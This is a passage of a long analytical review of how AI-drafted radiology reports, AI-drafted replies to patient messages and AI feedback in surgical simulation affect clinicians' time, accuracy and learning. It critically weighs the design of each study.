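The comparison set consisted of consecutive radiographs, while the set with drafts contained only those for which the radiologist had chosen to use one. If radiologists tended to dictate instead of using a draft that looked poor, the drafts would seem more useful than they were. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results need confirmation from a randomized trial.

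The radiologists changed, added or deleted words equal to 31% of the draft's length for the typical chest X-ray, and 63% for other X-rays. Yet the researchers found no evidence that the time saving was smaller for the other X-rays. So a draft can save time even when the edits go far beyond Tim Burdick's 30% threshold for patient messages. Many edits to a radiology report may be quick, such as deleting a line or choosing a preferred phrase.

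Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which half had been written with AI drafts. They found no difference in clinical accuracy or text quality. The reviewers all agreed on the accuracy of only 61% of the reports, so the measure was noisy.

The team also counted addenda, the corrections that radiologists attach to a report after signing it. There were 16 among the reports without drafts and 17 among those with drafts. These similar counts offer little reassurance, because addenda reveal very few errors and drafts could add dozens without changing the count. In the MAIRA-X study, senior radiologists confirmed critical errors in 1.2% of ordinary signed reports. If Northwestern's radiologists made such errors equally often, 11,980 reports would contain about 144 of them, nine times the number of addenda.

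The same group has since extended its drafts to CT. Carey (2025), in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, previewed results from 52,230 scans, mostly of the brain, the abdomen and pelvis, or the chest. As before, radiologists could choose whether to use the draft, and the researchers compared their reports with earlier ones by the same radiologists. The drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, nearly a quarter of the reporting time.

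That is more than ten times the saving on an X-ray. A radiologist who reports 20 CT scans in a day would save almost two hours if that average holds. The CT study has the same design as the X-ray study, so it has the same gap. Carey gives only one measure of accuracy, the rate of addenda, which did not change.

### A shorter queue in Singapore

AI can also shorten the wait for a report by changing the order in which radiologists read images. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, by Sridharan, Png and colleagues, describes a test of AI sorting and drafting together at Changi General Hospital in Singapore.

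Eight experienced radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in the usual way, in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays again, but this time software had sorted the list by urgency and a reporting tool supplied the drafts. An image-analysis program checks each X-ray for ten types of abnormality, and the tool shows the radiologist any it detects. The radiologist accepts or rejects each finding, and the tool puts the accepted ones into a template. The radiologist can then add free text.

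The median time from opening an X-ray to finalizing the report fell by 73%, from two minutes to 32 seconds. Average turnaround time fell even further, from 876 minutes to 82. Unusually, the study measured turnaround from when the radiologist began the session rather than from when the X-ray arrived, so the 876 minutes are not how long a patient waited.

Sridharan and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of sorting from the effect of drafting, because they introduced both at once. Their figures still allow a rough division. Sorting can shorten the average wait only if the X-rays that are quickest to report go first, but this list put urgent X-rays first, and those took longer to report than normal ones. The median turnaround for normal X-rays also fell, from 672 minutes to 64, which sorting can't have caused.

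Faster reporting explains much of the fall in turnaround time, but not all of it. When a radiologist works through a list without a break, the wait for any one X-ray is the time spent on those ahead of it. Mean reporting time fell by 77%, so mean turnaround should have fallen by about as much, to roughly 200 minutes, but it fell to 82 minutes.

The most likely reason for the rest is that the first session was live work. Some of those X-rays may have reached the list hours after the session began, and that delay would have counted as waiting time. In the second session, all the X-rays were ready from the start. The hospital also used different software to time the two sessions.

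In the second session, with sorting, the median turnaround was 19 minutes for critical X-rays, such as those with a suspected pneumothorax, and 56 minutes for all X-rays. Without sorting, critical cases would presumably have waited about as long as the rest, so sorting shortened their wait by a little over half an hour. Normal X-rays waited about eight minutes longer than the overall median. These are estimates, and only 28 X-rays were critical, but the results suggest that sorting could considerably help a hospital worried about urgent cases, even if it never used AI drafts.

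The study did not assess accuracy. Radiologists rejected at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases and added one in 3.1%, which Sridharan and colleagues take as indirect evidence that they stayed vigilant. The rejections show that the radiologists weren't accepting everything, but not whether they rejected the right findings. The low rate of additions could mean that the AI missed very little, or that the radiologists stopped searching once they had dealt with its findings.

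### Fewer discrepancies, for an unknown reason

The most striking claim about accuracy comes from a company, Aidoc, which released results on November 30, 2026 for First Read, a system that drafts reports on CT scans and chest X-rays. First Read is still investigational, though Aidoc (2026) announced in June that the US Food and Drug Administration had granted it a "breakthrough" designation for chest X-rays.

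Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) describes a study in which independent specialists reviewed more than 20,000 reports without knowing which radiologists had used a draft. They rated each report on a scale adapted from RADPEER, a scoring system that American radiologists use to review one another's work. The table shows how often they found a clinically significant discrepancy.

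| | Without drafts | With drafts | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 4.4% | 2.4% | 2.0 percentage points | 45% |
| Chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% | 1.5 percentage points | 31% |

The absolute reductions are more useful to a hospital than the relative ones. If the drafts caused the whole difference, radiologists would avoid one significant discrepancy for every 50 CT scans or 67 chest X-rays they read with drafts. That would be a large benefit for a department that reads hundreds of scans a day.

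The study summary does not show whether the drafts caused the difference, because it does not describe how cases came to be read with or without them. It describes only the blinding of the reviewers, which prevents them from favouring one group of reports but does not make the two groups of scans alike.

Suppose that radiologists make significant errors on 2% of simple CT scans and 6% of complex ones, and that drafts have no effect on either rate. If 90% of the scans read with drafts were simple, compared with 40% of those read without them, the overall error rates would be 2.4% and 4.4%, the same rates that Aidoc reported. This mix of cases is invented and rather extreme, but smaller imbalances could account for part of the gap. Part of it could also arise if the more careful radiologists were more willing to use drafts.

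Aidoc calls the study preliminary and has not published how scans were assigned to come with or without a draft. If the assignment was random, a gap of two points across thousands of CT scans is strong evidence that the drafts prevent errors. The gap may have other causes if radiologists chose which scans came with a draft, or if the company compared different hospitals or different months. Until Aidoc publishes the method, the safest reading is that radiologists who used First Read did no worse than those who didn't, and perhaps considerably better.

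Aidoc's result is compatible with the finding at Northwestern that accuracy stayed the same. Huang's reviewers compared 400 reports written from drafts with 400 written without them. At Aidoc's rates for chest X-rays, they would have found about 13 significant discrepancies in the first group and 19 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. The Northwestern comparison was therefore too small to reliably detect an improvement of the size Aidoc reports, or a deterioration of the same size.

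### Why the savings range from 6% to 90%

The studies that timed radiologists with and without drafts give the following average or median times per report.

| Radiologists and scans | Without draft | With draft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong's five readers, chest X-rays | 34.2 s | 19.8 s | 42% |
| Khoobi's eight readers, compared with free text | 88.1 s | 25 s | 72% |
| Khoobi's eight readers, compared with an empty form | 37.3 s | 25 s | 33% |
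| Acosta and colleagues, chest CT | 573 s | 435 s | 24% |
| Wang and colleagues, chest CT, junior | 379.5 s | 271.5 s | 28% |
| Wang and colleagues, chest CT, mid-level | 539 s | 373 s | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues, abdominal CT, junior | 467 s | 391.5 s | 16% |
| Wang and colleagues, abdominal CT, mid-level | 442.5 s | 415 s | 6% |
| Huang and colleagues, all X-rays | 189.2 s | 159.8 s | 15.5% |
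| Sridharan and colleagues, normal chest X-rays | 120 s | 12 s | 90% |
| Sridharan and colleagues, critical chest X-rays | 180 s | 116 s | 36% |

In the Singapore figures, the time saved fell from 88% for X-rays without any findings to 63% for those with one, 48% for those with two and 43% for those with three or more. Radiologists do not need to edit a normal draft if they agree with it, but they have to make a decision about each abnormality and perhaps describe it better. A clinic that mostly screens healthy people should therefore save more time than an intensive care unit.

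The 90% saving on normal X-rays is also somewhat suspect, because the radiologists may have spent less time looking at the images. They spent a median of 12 seconds on each X-ray, including looking at it and finalizing the report. If the draft saved only writing time, they could have spent at most 12 of the original 120 seconds looking. That may have been all they needed, and the unaided times are imprecise because they seem to have been recorded in whole minutes. Otherwise, the radiologists looked for less time once the AI had called the X-ray normal. Sridharan and colleagues suggest that radiologists finalize a normal report more readily when the AI agrees with them. This saves time when the AI is right, but they would also spend only about 12 seconds on an X-ray if the draft had missed an abnormality.

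Percentages can mislead when the starting times differ. Hong's readers saved 14 seconds per X-ray, or 42%, while Northwestern's radiologists saved 29 seconds, or only 15.5%. An unaided report took 34 seconds in Hong's laboratory study and 189 seconds at Northwestern, where hospital radiologists also have to deal with patients' histories, earlier scans and interruptions. A draft does little to shorten most of that work. Applying the laboratory percentage to a hospital's working day would overestimate the benefit several times over.

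How the researchers set up the task also matters. The Singapore radiologists had to use the reporting tool in the second session, and every X-ray on their list already had a signed report. At Northwestern, the drafts were optional and the reports went to the doctors treating the patients. People probably check more slowly when a mistake would have consequences, although none of these studies tested that directly.

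Time savings did not consistently rise or fall with experience. In Khoobi's study, novices were faster with the form and faster still with the AI, while the more experienced residents showed no clear extra saving from the AI. In Singapore, where all eight radiologists had at least nine years' experience, the two chest specialists saved 79% of their time, and the neuroradiologists and other specialists outside chest and body imaging saved 47%. One possible explanation for both results is that novices gain most from being told what to look for, and experts in the field gain most from being able to confirm or dismiss a suggestion at a glance. Radiologists reading outside their own field may not be able to confirm or dismiss suggestions as quickly. This is only a reasonable guess, because it rests on two chest specialists and four novices.

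Individual habits can affect reading time more than seniority does. One of Hong's five readers, who distrusted the drafts throughout, took longer with them than without. One of the three readers in the 2024 pilot was slightly faster with drafts on the typical scan, but slower on average (1,015 seconds with drafts, 947 without) because a few scans took much longer. In the Astra trial, the mid-level radiologists were slower than the juniors on chest CT even without drafts. When a study has three or six readers, replacing one of them could change its main result.

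Unlike software that only marks suspicious areas, a draft takes over some of the radiologist's writing. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to track down every mark and decide whether it is real. Sridharan and colleagues cite a study of prostate MRI in which AI-assisted detection made the whole process take longer, and another of chest X-rays in which AI assistance made no significant difference to efficiency. A draft with too many doubtful findings can still add more work than it saves, and the 6% saving on abdominal CT suggests that Astra came close to doing so.

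## What happens when clinicians answer patients from AI drafts?

AI drafts have made most radiologists faster, but they have helped much less with answering patients' messages. In most live deployments, clinicians use about one draft in five as a starting point and spend roughly as long on their messages as before, though many say the work feels lighter.

Hospitals started using AI drafts because their inboxes were filling up. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020. Office visits also rose over those years, so the messages added to the existing work.

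### Two pilots in the summer of 2023

Stanford Health Care and UC San Diego Health were among the first health systems to try GPT-4 drafts in live inboxes, both through Epic's software. Stanford's pilot lasted five weeks and covered 162 physicians, nurses, pharmacists and other clinicians in primary care and gastroenterology. They saw the draft beside the patient's message and could click to start from it or from a blank reply. On average, clinicians used the drafts 20% of the time, according to a review by Hu and colleagues. Reading and writing times did not change, but scores for task load and exhaustion fell significantly.

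The 20% is an average of the clinicians' individual rates, so a clinician who answered ten messages counts as much as one who answered 300. Overall, clinicians used only about 14% of the 9,621 drafts available for messages they answered. A quarter of the answered messages had no draft, so about 11% of all replies started from a draft.

Clinicians used so few drafts that an effect on time would be hard to detect. Stanford compared the average time per reply, with or without a draft, before and during the pilot. The average was about 260 seconds before the pilot. If every draft that clinicians used had saved 30% of that, the average would have fallen by less than nine seconds. It rose by 12 seconds, but clinicians varied so much that the pilot could not have reliably detected a change of less than about 25 seconds. The result makes a large saving across the whole inbox unlikely, but it gives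 little information about the replies that did start from a draft.

The UC San Diego study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), had a control group, unlike Stanford's. It randomly assigned 25 primary care physicians to receive the drafts immediately and 27 to receive them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians in the same departments, who had not volunteered, worked without drafts throughout.

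With access to drafts, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading and sent replies that were 17.9% longer. Their writing time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be chance. Before the trial, the first group took 26 seconds to read a typical message and 70 seconds to answer it, so the changes nearly cancel out, with about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing.

A physician with a draft has to read both the patient's message and the draft, and Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that some of the extra time may have gone into looking for invented content. But the volunteers may also have read more slowly because they were in a study. In the first three weeks, median reading time rose by five seconds among volunteers with drafts, four seconds among volunteers still waiting for them, and one second among physicians who had not volunteered. The 21.8% increase in reading time comes from a statistical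 model that combines all three groups, so it is less certain than one might expect from a randomized study.

In the published examples, the physicians rewrote much of the AI drafts. One patient's knee had improved but an elbow now hurt, and the 103-word draft raised the possibility of an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the opening sentence about the knee, advised against an X-ray before an examination, and shortened the message to 59 words. In another case, the draft offered to write a prescription for a dose that the pharmacy had in stock. The physician kept the good wishes for the patient's trip to Thailand, but asked what the patient thought about the risk of side effects at such a high dose.

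### Starting from a draft and keeping it

Clinicians at the University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands seemed much keener to use AI drafts. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 of them in 14 specialties for 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of their 919 replies.

Clinicians who started from a draft did not always keep it. In 302 of the 529 replies that began with a draft, less than 10% of the wording matched the draft, by the study's main measure. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues think some clinicians may have clicked on the draft by accident. In the other 227, a quarter of all replies, the clinician clearly built on the draft. Counting only these replies, the Dutch rate is not far from the American ones.

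The stricter standard may be too strict, however. Replies that kept almost nothing of their drafts by the first measure still had a 58% overlap with them by the study's second measure of shared words, compared with 16% for replies started from scratch. Many of the clinicians who appeared to discard their drafts probably kept more than the first measure suggests.

The hospital's logs also record how long clinicians spent reading and writing. The figures below are medians, so the two times do not add up to the total.

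| How the reply began | Replies | Reading | Writing | Total | Length sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s | 34 words |
| From a draft, less than 10% matched | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s | 37 words |
| From a draft, 10% or more matched | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s | 54 words |

Clinicians who kept much of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing their replies than those who started with a blank page, but 19 seconds more reading. The four-second difference in total time was well within what chance could produce.

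Replies took longest to write when the clinician started from a draft and then replaced most of it, longer even than replies written from scratch. This fits Dartmouth's warning that editing a draft can take longer than writing a reply. Nobody knows in advance which drafts will need this much rewriting, so a fair estimate of the time drafts save has to include them.

The replies that kept the draft were also about 60%, or 20 words, longer than those written from scratch. These clinicians wrote almost twice as fast per word sent, but the time gained went into longer replies instead of a shorter working day. The extra words may have been worthwhile if they reassured or informed the patient, but patients in the study were not asked what length they preferred.

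All these comparisons also fail to separate the effect of the drafts from differences between departments. Neurologists started from the draft in 95% of their replies and oncologists in 21%, although every specialty had the same prompts. Rheumatology, gastroenterology and oncology wrote three quarters of the replies that started from a blank page. Some of the difference between the rows may therefore reflect the kinds of questions these departments receive.

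### Drafts for messages that need no reply

Soumik Mandal and colleagues, in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), analysed the activity logs of 75 clinicians and support staff at NYU's health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The study covered more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. Staff started from the AI draft 19.4% of the time. The rate rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital refined its prompts, most clearly among physicians.

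Replies that started from an AI draft took a median of 331 seconds, 6.76% less than the 355 seconds for other replies. Mandal and colleagues call this turnaround time, but it is probably closer to the time a person spends dealing with the message, since a median of under six minutes can hardly include the hours a message may wait in an inbox.

The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no reply. Some of those messages, such as a patient's thank-you, presumably didn't need one, and staff may have handled others by phone. But anyone who opened one of these messages could find a draft there.

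Time spent on unused drafts can easily cancel out the time saved, as a rough calculation shows. Out of 1,000 messages, staff answer 200 and, at a rate of 19.4%, use a draft for about 39 of them. If each of those drafts saves 24 seconds, the total saving is about 16 minutes. Staff would lose that saving if they spent one second on each of the 961 unused drafts. This assumes that the 19.4% refers to answered messages and that someone at least glances at every draft, but staff wouldn't have to read much to lose the saving. NYU Tandon acknowledges that the time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the time saved.

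### Slower overall, faster with a draft

The largest study so far comes from Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York and appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in 2026. It covered 983,154 first responses that 1,542 clinicians sent to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025. The hospital introduced Epic's drafting tool in December 2024. Turnaround time was 8.6% longer afterward, but 29.5% shorter for replies that used a draft.

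Two summaries have opposite headlines. Yesil (2026), in *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time*, emphasized the overall slowdown, while Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, emphasized the speed of replies that used drafts. Both findings can be true because the 8.6% slowdown compares the periods before and after the tool arrived, whether or not anyone used a draft, while the 29.5% figure for faster replies covers only those for which clinicians chose to use one.

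As with Aidoc's CT scans, an easier mix of cases can produce such a gap even if the drafts have no effect. Suppose clinicians answered 50 simple messages after five hours each and 50 complex ones after 15 hours before they had the tool. Then the inbox gets busier, and every reply takes an hour longer, with or without a draft. Clinicians use drafts for 15 of the simple messages and five of the complex ones.

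| Replies | Simple messages | Complex messages | Average turnaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, all | 50 at 5 h | 50 at 15 h | 10 h |
| After, with a draft | 15 at 6 h | 5 at 16 h | 8.5 h |
| After, without a draft | 35 at 6 h | 45 at 16 h | 11.6 h |
| After, all | 50 at 6 h | 50 at 16 h | 11 h |

In this invented hospital, turnaround time rises by 10% after the tool arrives, and replies with a draft are 27% faster than replies without one. These figures are close to Columbia's, but here the drafts didn't change how long anyone took to reply. Clinicians mostly used them for messages that were quick to answer anyway. Comparing replies within one type of message, such as questions about test results, would remove some of this bias but not all of it, because a question about a normal cholesterol level is easier to answer than one about a possible tumour.

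The drafts at Columbia may also have had a benefit that something else outweighed. If 15% of replies had used a draft and these were 29.5% faster than the rest, the rest would have had to become about 14% slower to produce the overall rise. A growing number of messages or a change in staffing could do this. Clinicians may also have started to prioritize messages that had usable drafts, which would leave the difficult ones waiting longer. Yesil blames the extra step of supervising the drafts. This could contribute, but in the Dutch and San Diego studies the extra reading took seconds per message, very little compared with a wait of several hours.

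The same reasoning applies to the 29.5% reduction in turnaround. Writing a reply took between one and three minutes in the studies that timed it. For a message that waits ten hours, eliminating the writing would shorten the turnaround by less than 1%. If drafts caused much of the reduction, they must have done so mainly by getting clinicians to start replying sooner. A doctor with three minutes between appointments may put off a message that needs a reply from scratch but answer one that comes with a decent draft.

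Columbia's figures on evening and weekend work fit this explanation. Using a draft lowered the share of replies sent after hours by 3.67 percentage points when a question about test results arrived during clinic hours, but raised it by 4.52 points when a message arrived outside clinic hours. Yesil suggests that drafts help clinicians finish routine questions before they go home, but also make it easier to answer late messages from home. Overall, the tool made no significant difference to after-hours work. A patient may be glad of a quick reply at night, but the doctor has to work in the evening to send it. The after-hours results also depended on how the researchers defined working hours, so the exact percentages are less certain than the general pattern.

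### Which corrections take the time

Edits to AI drafts differ widely, which an average time per reply doesn't show. In the 84 corrections analysed in *Editing with AI*, doctors deleted redundant details 63 times, added missing or patient-specific information 43 times, corrected wrong or ambiguous content 27 times, and reworded for clarity only nine times. The paper also found that much of the doctors' mental effort went into searching long drafts for problems, and one doctor described the answers as a "maze of information".

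*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how long physicians spent on different kinds of edits to AI-drafted messages. Messages with edits to the clinical interpretation, such as what a test result means for the patient, took the most time each. Edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so common.

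Quick corrections can take more time in total than slow ones if they are needed more often. In a hypothetical set of 100 replies, correcting an interpretation takes 90 seconds and is needed in five replies, for a total of seven and a half minutes. Correcting an appointment takes only 20 seconds but is needed in 30 replies, for a total of ten minutes.

A hospital can prevent many scheduling errors by giving the software the clinic's rules and appointment calendar. Some of Ohio State's drafts were wrong about how the clinic worked, and one San Diego physician complained that the drafts always recommended an appointment, which was little use to patients who needed urgent help. Fixing these problems might save more time than using a more capable model would. But a clinical interpretation requires a judgement about the patient, and a physician may well need the 90 seconds to make it. If a hospital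 tries to eliminate this time, its physicians could stop thinking about the result.

### Nurses, pharmacists and physicians

Staff other than physicians often answer patients' messages. In Stanford's gastroenterology clinics, the average nurse in the pilot replied to 246 messages in five weeks and the average physician to 19. The nurses used 29% of their drafts and the physicians 24%. In primary care, clinical pharmacists used 44% of their drafts, the highest rate of any group, while physicians used 15% and nurses 11%. That part of the pilot included only eight pharmacists and four nurses, so a few individuals could have determined the ranking.

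Results at other hospitals were similar. Hu and colleagues describe a pilot in which 27 physicians used 17.5% of their drafts. Usage rose to 35.8% in a later phase, after 17 nurses had joined, but the hospital had also revised its prompts by then. Only 2.6% of the drafts were sent with little or no editing. In another pilot, nurses were more likely than physicians to recommend the tool, and more than 90% of them believed it improved efficiency, empathy and tone. However, that pilot had only 12 nurses, and the medical assistants, who are also support staff, were less enthusiastic.

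The two groups also want different drafts. At NYU, physicians more often used short, neutral drafts, while support staff preferred warmer ones. A physician who has known a patient for years may find a long, sympathetic draft useless, because they already know what they want to say and how the patient likes to hear it. One physician in San Diego used the drafts most when covering for colleagues, whose patients they did not know well. Nurses and pharmacists who answer for a whole clinic often don't know the patients well either.

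If drafts let support staff answer more messages themselves, physicians could save time even if no single reply gets faster. TechTarget, a trade publisher, reports that the NYU researchers saw signs of this. A study that measures only how long physicians take per message would miss this benefit, and might show physicians getting slower because they would be left with the harder messages. Support staff would also check more of the drafts, and they may be less able to notice a clinical error because they have less medical training.

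### Lighter work that takes just as long

After Stanford's pilot, clinicians' average task-load score had fallen from 61 to 47 on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average work-exhaustion score had fallen from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, although the logs showed no time savings to explain either change. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which includes 35 studies of AI drafts, similarly reports that many clinicians felt less burdened but measured time savings were inconsistent.

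Drafts could make replying easier without making it faster. Correcting a text is usually easier than starting one, especially at the end of a long day, even if both take two and a half minutes. One Stanford clinician realized that part of the effort of replying was translating medical knowledge into language for patients, and found that the draft did some of that translation. Writing kindly also takes effort, and a San Diego physician liked the drafts' empathic tone because "it makes me feel better sending it". A log that records only when a message was opened and when the reply was sent would not capture any of these benefits.

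Some clinicians distinguish between reducing mental load and saving time. In one of the primary care pilots that Hu and colleagues review, 72% of the clinicians who answered a survey thought the tool could reduce their mental load, but only 41% thought it could reduce their time in the inbox. At Stanford, by contrast, 12 of the 13 written comments about time were positive, although replies had not become faster on average. The clinicians who made those comments may have saved time themselves, or the work may have seemed quicker because it was easier.

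The evidence for the relief is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. Only 73 of Stanford's 162 clinicians completed the surveys both before and after the pilot. People who liked the drafts may have been more willing to fill in the second survey, although a $20 gift card gave the others some reason to do so. The pilot had no control group, so nobody knows how the scores would have changed without the drafts. It ran in July and August, when some clinicians may have just had a holiday. The clinicians also knew that their hospital was trying to lighten their workload, and a new tool can improve morale for a few weeks whether or not it works.

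Clinicians also seem to have used the drafts too rarely for them to explain a 14-point drop in task load. The average clinician in the pilot started a reply from a draft fewer than nine times in five weeks, or less than twice a week. Those who answered the surveys may have used more drafts, and reading a draft may help even if the clinician then writes a different reply, but something else probably accounts for much of the drop.

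UC San Diego could have tested whether the drafts relieve cognitive burden, since it had a randomized waiting list and a survey. The university announced in *Study reveals AI enhances physician patient communication* that the drafts had helped to do so. But Tai-Seale and colleagues published no burden scores, only how likely the physicians were to recommend the drafts and their reasons. Some physicians praised the tone or the head start, while another wrote that the tool "ended up creating more work for me".

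## What has AI-first feedback done for surgical trainees?

Medical students practicing on simulators have improved with AI feedback, and in one trial they did best when a neurosurgical resident used the AI's alerts to give personalized advice. But very few studies have tested whether trainees learn more when a surgeon corrects AI-written feedback, as clinicians do with AI-drafted radiology reports and patient messages.

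"AI feedback" can mean three things. Some software rates the comments that surgeons have already made, so it assesses the teacher. Some software measures a trainee's performance, and an instructor gives the advice. Other software writes the advice itself. Only this last kind produces anything like a draft report, and the evidence for it is the weakest.

### Rating the teacher's words

Much surgical teaching consists of brief remarks during an operation. Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, analysed 4,210 remarks that trainers made to trainees during robot-assisted urological operations. The remarks averaged eight words, and there were about 130 per operation. Surgical residents picked them out of the recordings and transcribed them. The dataset also records what trainees did after each remark, and in 44%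 of cases they changed something.

Researchers first sorted such remarks by hand. Wong, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Classification System for Live Surgical Feedback*, classified 3,711 teaching interactions by what prompted the remark, what the trainer said and how the trainee responded. Sorting by hand takes experts a lot of time, so later work used topic modelling, in which software groups remarks with similar content, such as those about positioning a needle. But the software would probably group an order to move the needle left now with a suggestion to try it slightly further left.

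Kocielnik's team therefore used GPT-4o, an LLM, to look for differences in how trainers speak. In five separate sessions, the model received definitions of effective feedback and 50 random remarks, and proposed qualities that a reader could score from 1 to 5. The researchers merged the proposals that produced similar scores, which left six: encouragement, urgency, actionability, timeliness, clarity and reflection (whether the remark makes trainees think about their own performance). GPT-4o then scored every remark on all six.

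The researchers used the AUROC to measure how well these scores predicted the trainee's response. The AUROC is the probability that a prediction model ranks a remark that was followed by a change in behaviour above one that wasn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Information used for the prediction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Topics found by software | 0.69 |
| Categories made by experts | 0.70 |
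| The six AI quality scores | 0.75 |
| Expert categories and AI quality scores together | 0.78 |

The software's topics predicted behaviour about as well as the experts' categories did, and how trainers spoke added information beyond what they said.

Trainees more often changed what they were doing after remarks that scored high for timeliness or actionability. After remarks that invited reflection, such as "so what does that tell you?", they were less likely to change what they were doing and more likely to reply. Because a question calls for an answer, an immediate change in behaviour is a poor measure of teaching. If a hospital used this measure to coach its surgeons, they might give more orders and ask fewer questions. Kocielnik and colleagues note that trainees may simply be complying, and that further study is needed to show whether the scores can improve learning.

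The timeliness result is also less reliable. When two people scored 30 of the remarks, GPT-4o's scores agreed well with theirs on the other five qualities (weighted kappas of 0.68 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on timeliness (0.54). The two people didn't agree much with each other on timeliness either (0.44), presumably because a transcript line doesn't show when the trainee made the mistake.

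This software gives trainees no feedback, so surgeons have no draft to correct. Kocielnik's team suggests that the software's scores could help a drafting system choose between several ways of phrasing the same advice.

### One AI, three ways of teaching

A randomized trial at McGill University in Montreal tested what an instructor adds to an AI system's measurements. Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance*, analysed results from 87 medical students who practised removing a brain tumour in virtual reality with as little bleeding and damage to healthy tissue as possible.

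The AI assessed each student every 0.2 seconds on five measures: the risk of bleeding, the risk of injuring healthy tissue, the force applied with each of two instruments, and the distance between the instrument tips. It registered an error when a measure differed from the expert benchmark by more than one standard deviation for over a second.

In one group, the AI then spoke a set instruction. In another, a resident saw a coloured alert and read the same instruction aloud word for word. In the last group, a resident saw the alert but could choose the words. If the AI's instruction is the draft, the residents who read it aloud were like radiologists who sign every draft unchanged, and the resident who spoke freely was like a radiologist who rewrites them.

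Every student did six five-minute practice tasks, with feedback on all but the first and last. They then spent 13 minutes on a more realistic tumour, again without feedback, to test whether the skill carried over. The AI's overall score runs from −1 for a novice to 1 for an expert.

| | AI voice | Resident reading the AI's words | Resident giving personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 | 29 | 28 |
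| Score on first practice task | −0.58 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| Score on realistic tumour | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

On the realistic tumour, the students with personal advice scored significantly higher than both other groups, and they had a lower risk of causing bleeding or injury than the AI-voice group. Their average was still below zero, on the novice side of the scale. They scored 0.18 higher than the students who heard a resident read the AI's words, a difference that only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). This comparison is the most relevant to drafting because both groups had a human instructor and the same alerts.

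A human voice may help even when the advice is no better. In the fifth practice task, students who heard a resident read the AI's words scored 0.23 higher than those who heard the AI say them. In a commentary on the trial, *Intelligent, Human-Centric Delivery Is Needed to Maximize AI*, Pugh, Alikhani and Rodman conclude that how people interact with an AI system matters as much as its accuracy. They add that the group with the human reader also did better on the realistic tumour. That difference was only 0.03, which could easily be chance. The resident's presence may have improved the students' performance during the lesson without teaching them anything extra.

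In the sixth practice task, when the feedback stopped, the three groups' overall scores no longer differed significantly. Giglio and colleagues suggest that the students were tired, but the advantage of personal advice reappeared in the realistic task that followed, when they were probably at least as tired. The whole trial took place in a single 90-minute session, so a test some days later would have given a better idea of what the students had learned.

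The students with personal advice also found the training harder, rating its intrinsic cognitive load (the mental effort of understanding the material itself) 0.56 points higher on a five-point scale than the AI-voice group did. They reported more emotions such as frustration and fear. Giglio's team had expected the opposite. Advice that changes with the situation probably takes more thought than a few set phrases. According to the commentary, some difficulty helps learning to last, but it is unknown whether it did so here.

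One resident taught everyone in the group that received personal advice, while two others read out the AI's words, so the trial can't separate the value of personal advice from that resident's skill as a teacher. The AI that produced the alerts also scored the students, so an instructor who reacted to the alerts was in effect teaching what the AI would score.

The result of an earlier trial at the same laboratory depended on who rated the students. In *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (2024), students taught by the AI scored 0.33 higher on the AI's scale than students taught in person by experts. But when human experts rated the students without knowing who had taught them, the two groups scored about the same, 4.30 and 4.11 on a seven-point scale.

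Giglio's trial also had no group whose instructor worked without AI data. It gives some evidence that an instructor with the data teaches better than the AI alone, but not that the data made the instructor better. Instructors in the 2024 trial couldn't see the AI's data, but the instructors and training sessions were different, so comparing the two trials can't show whether the data helped.

A pooled analysis of such trials has the same problem. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* (Hanna, Gad and colleagues, 2026) found no difference between AI tutoring and expert teaching on the AI's scale after excluding one trial with an unusually large effect. Only two trials remained, and in one of them, Giglio's, the experts also relied on AI.

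### When the expert goes first

A trainee who follows an AI's measurements closely may neglect whatever it doesn't measure. Giglio's team cites an earlier study in which a simulator course with AI feedback had the unintended effect of worsening some measures of efficiency. An instructor who watches the whole performance could notice this.

The instructor may also be most useful at the beginning. The McGill laboratory ran a randomized crossover trial, in which trainees received both AI feedback and expert instruction, one after the other. According to Giglio and colleagues' summary, AI feedback significantly improved performance when it came after expert instruction. Trainees in the second session also benefit from their practice in the first, so the best evidence comes from comparing the two orders.

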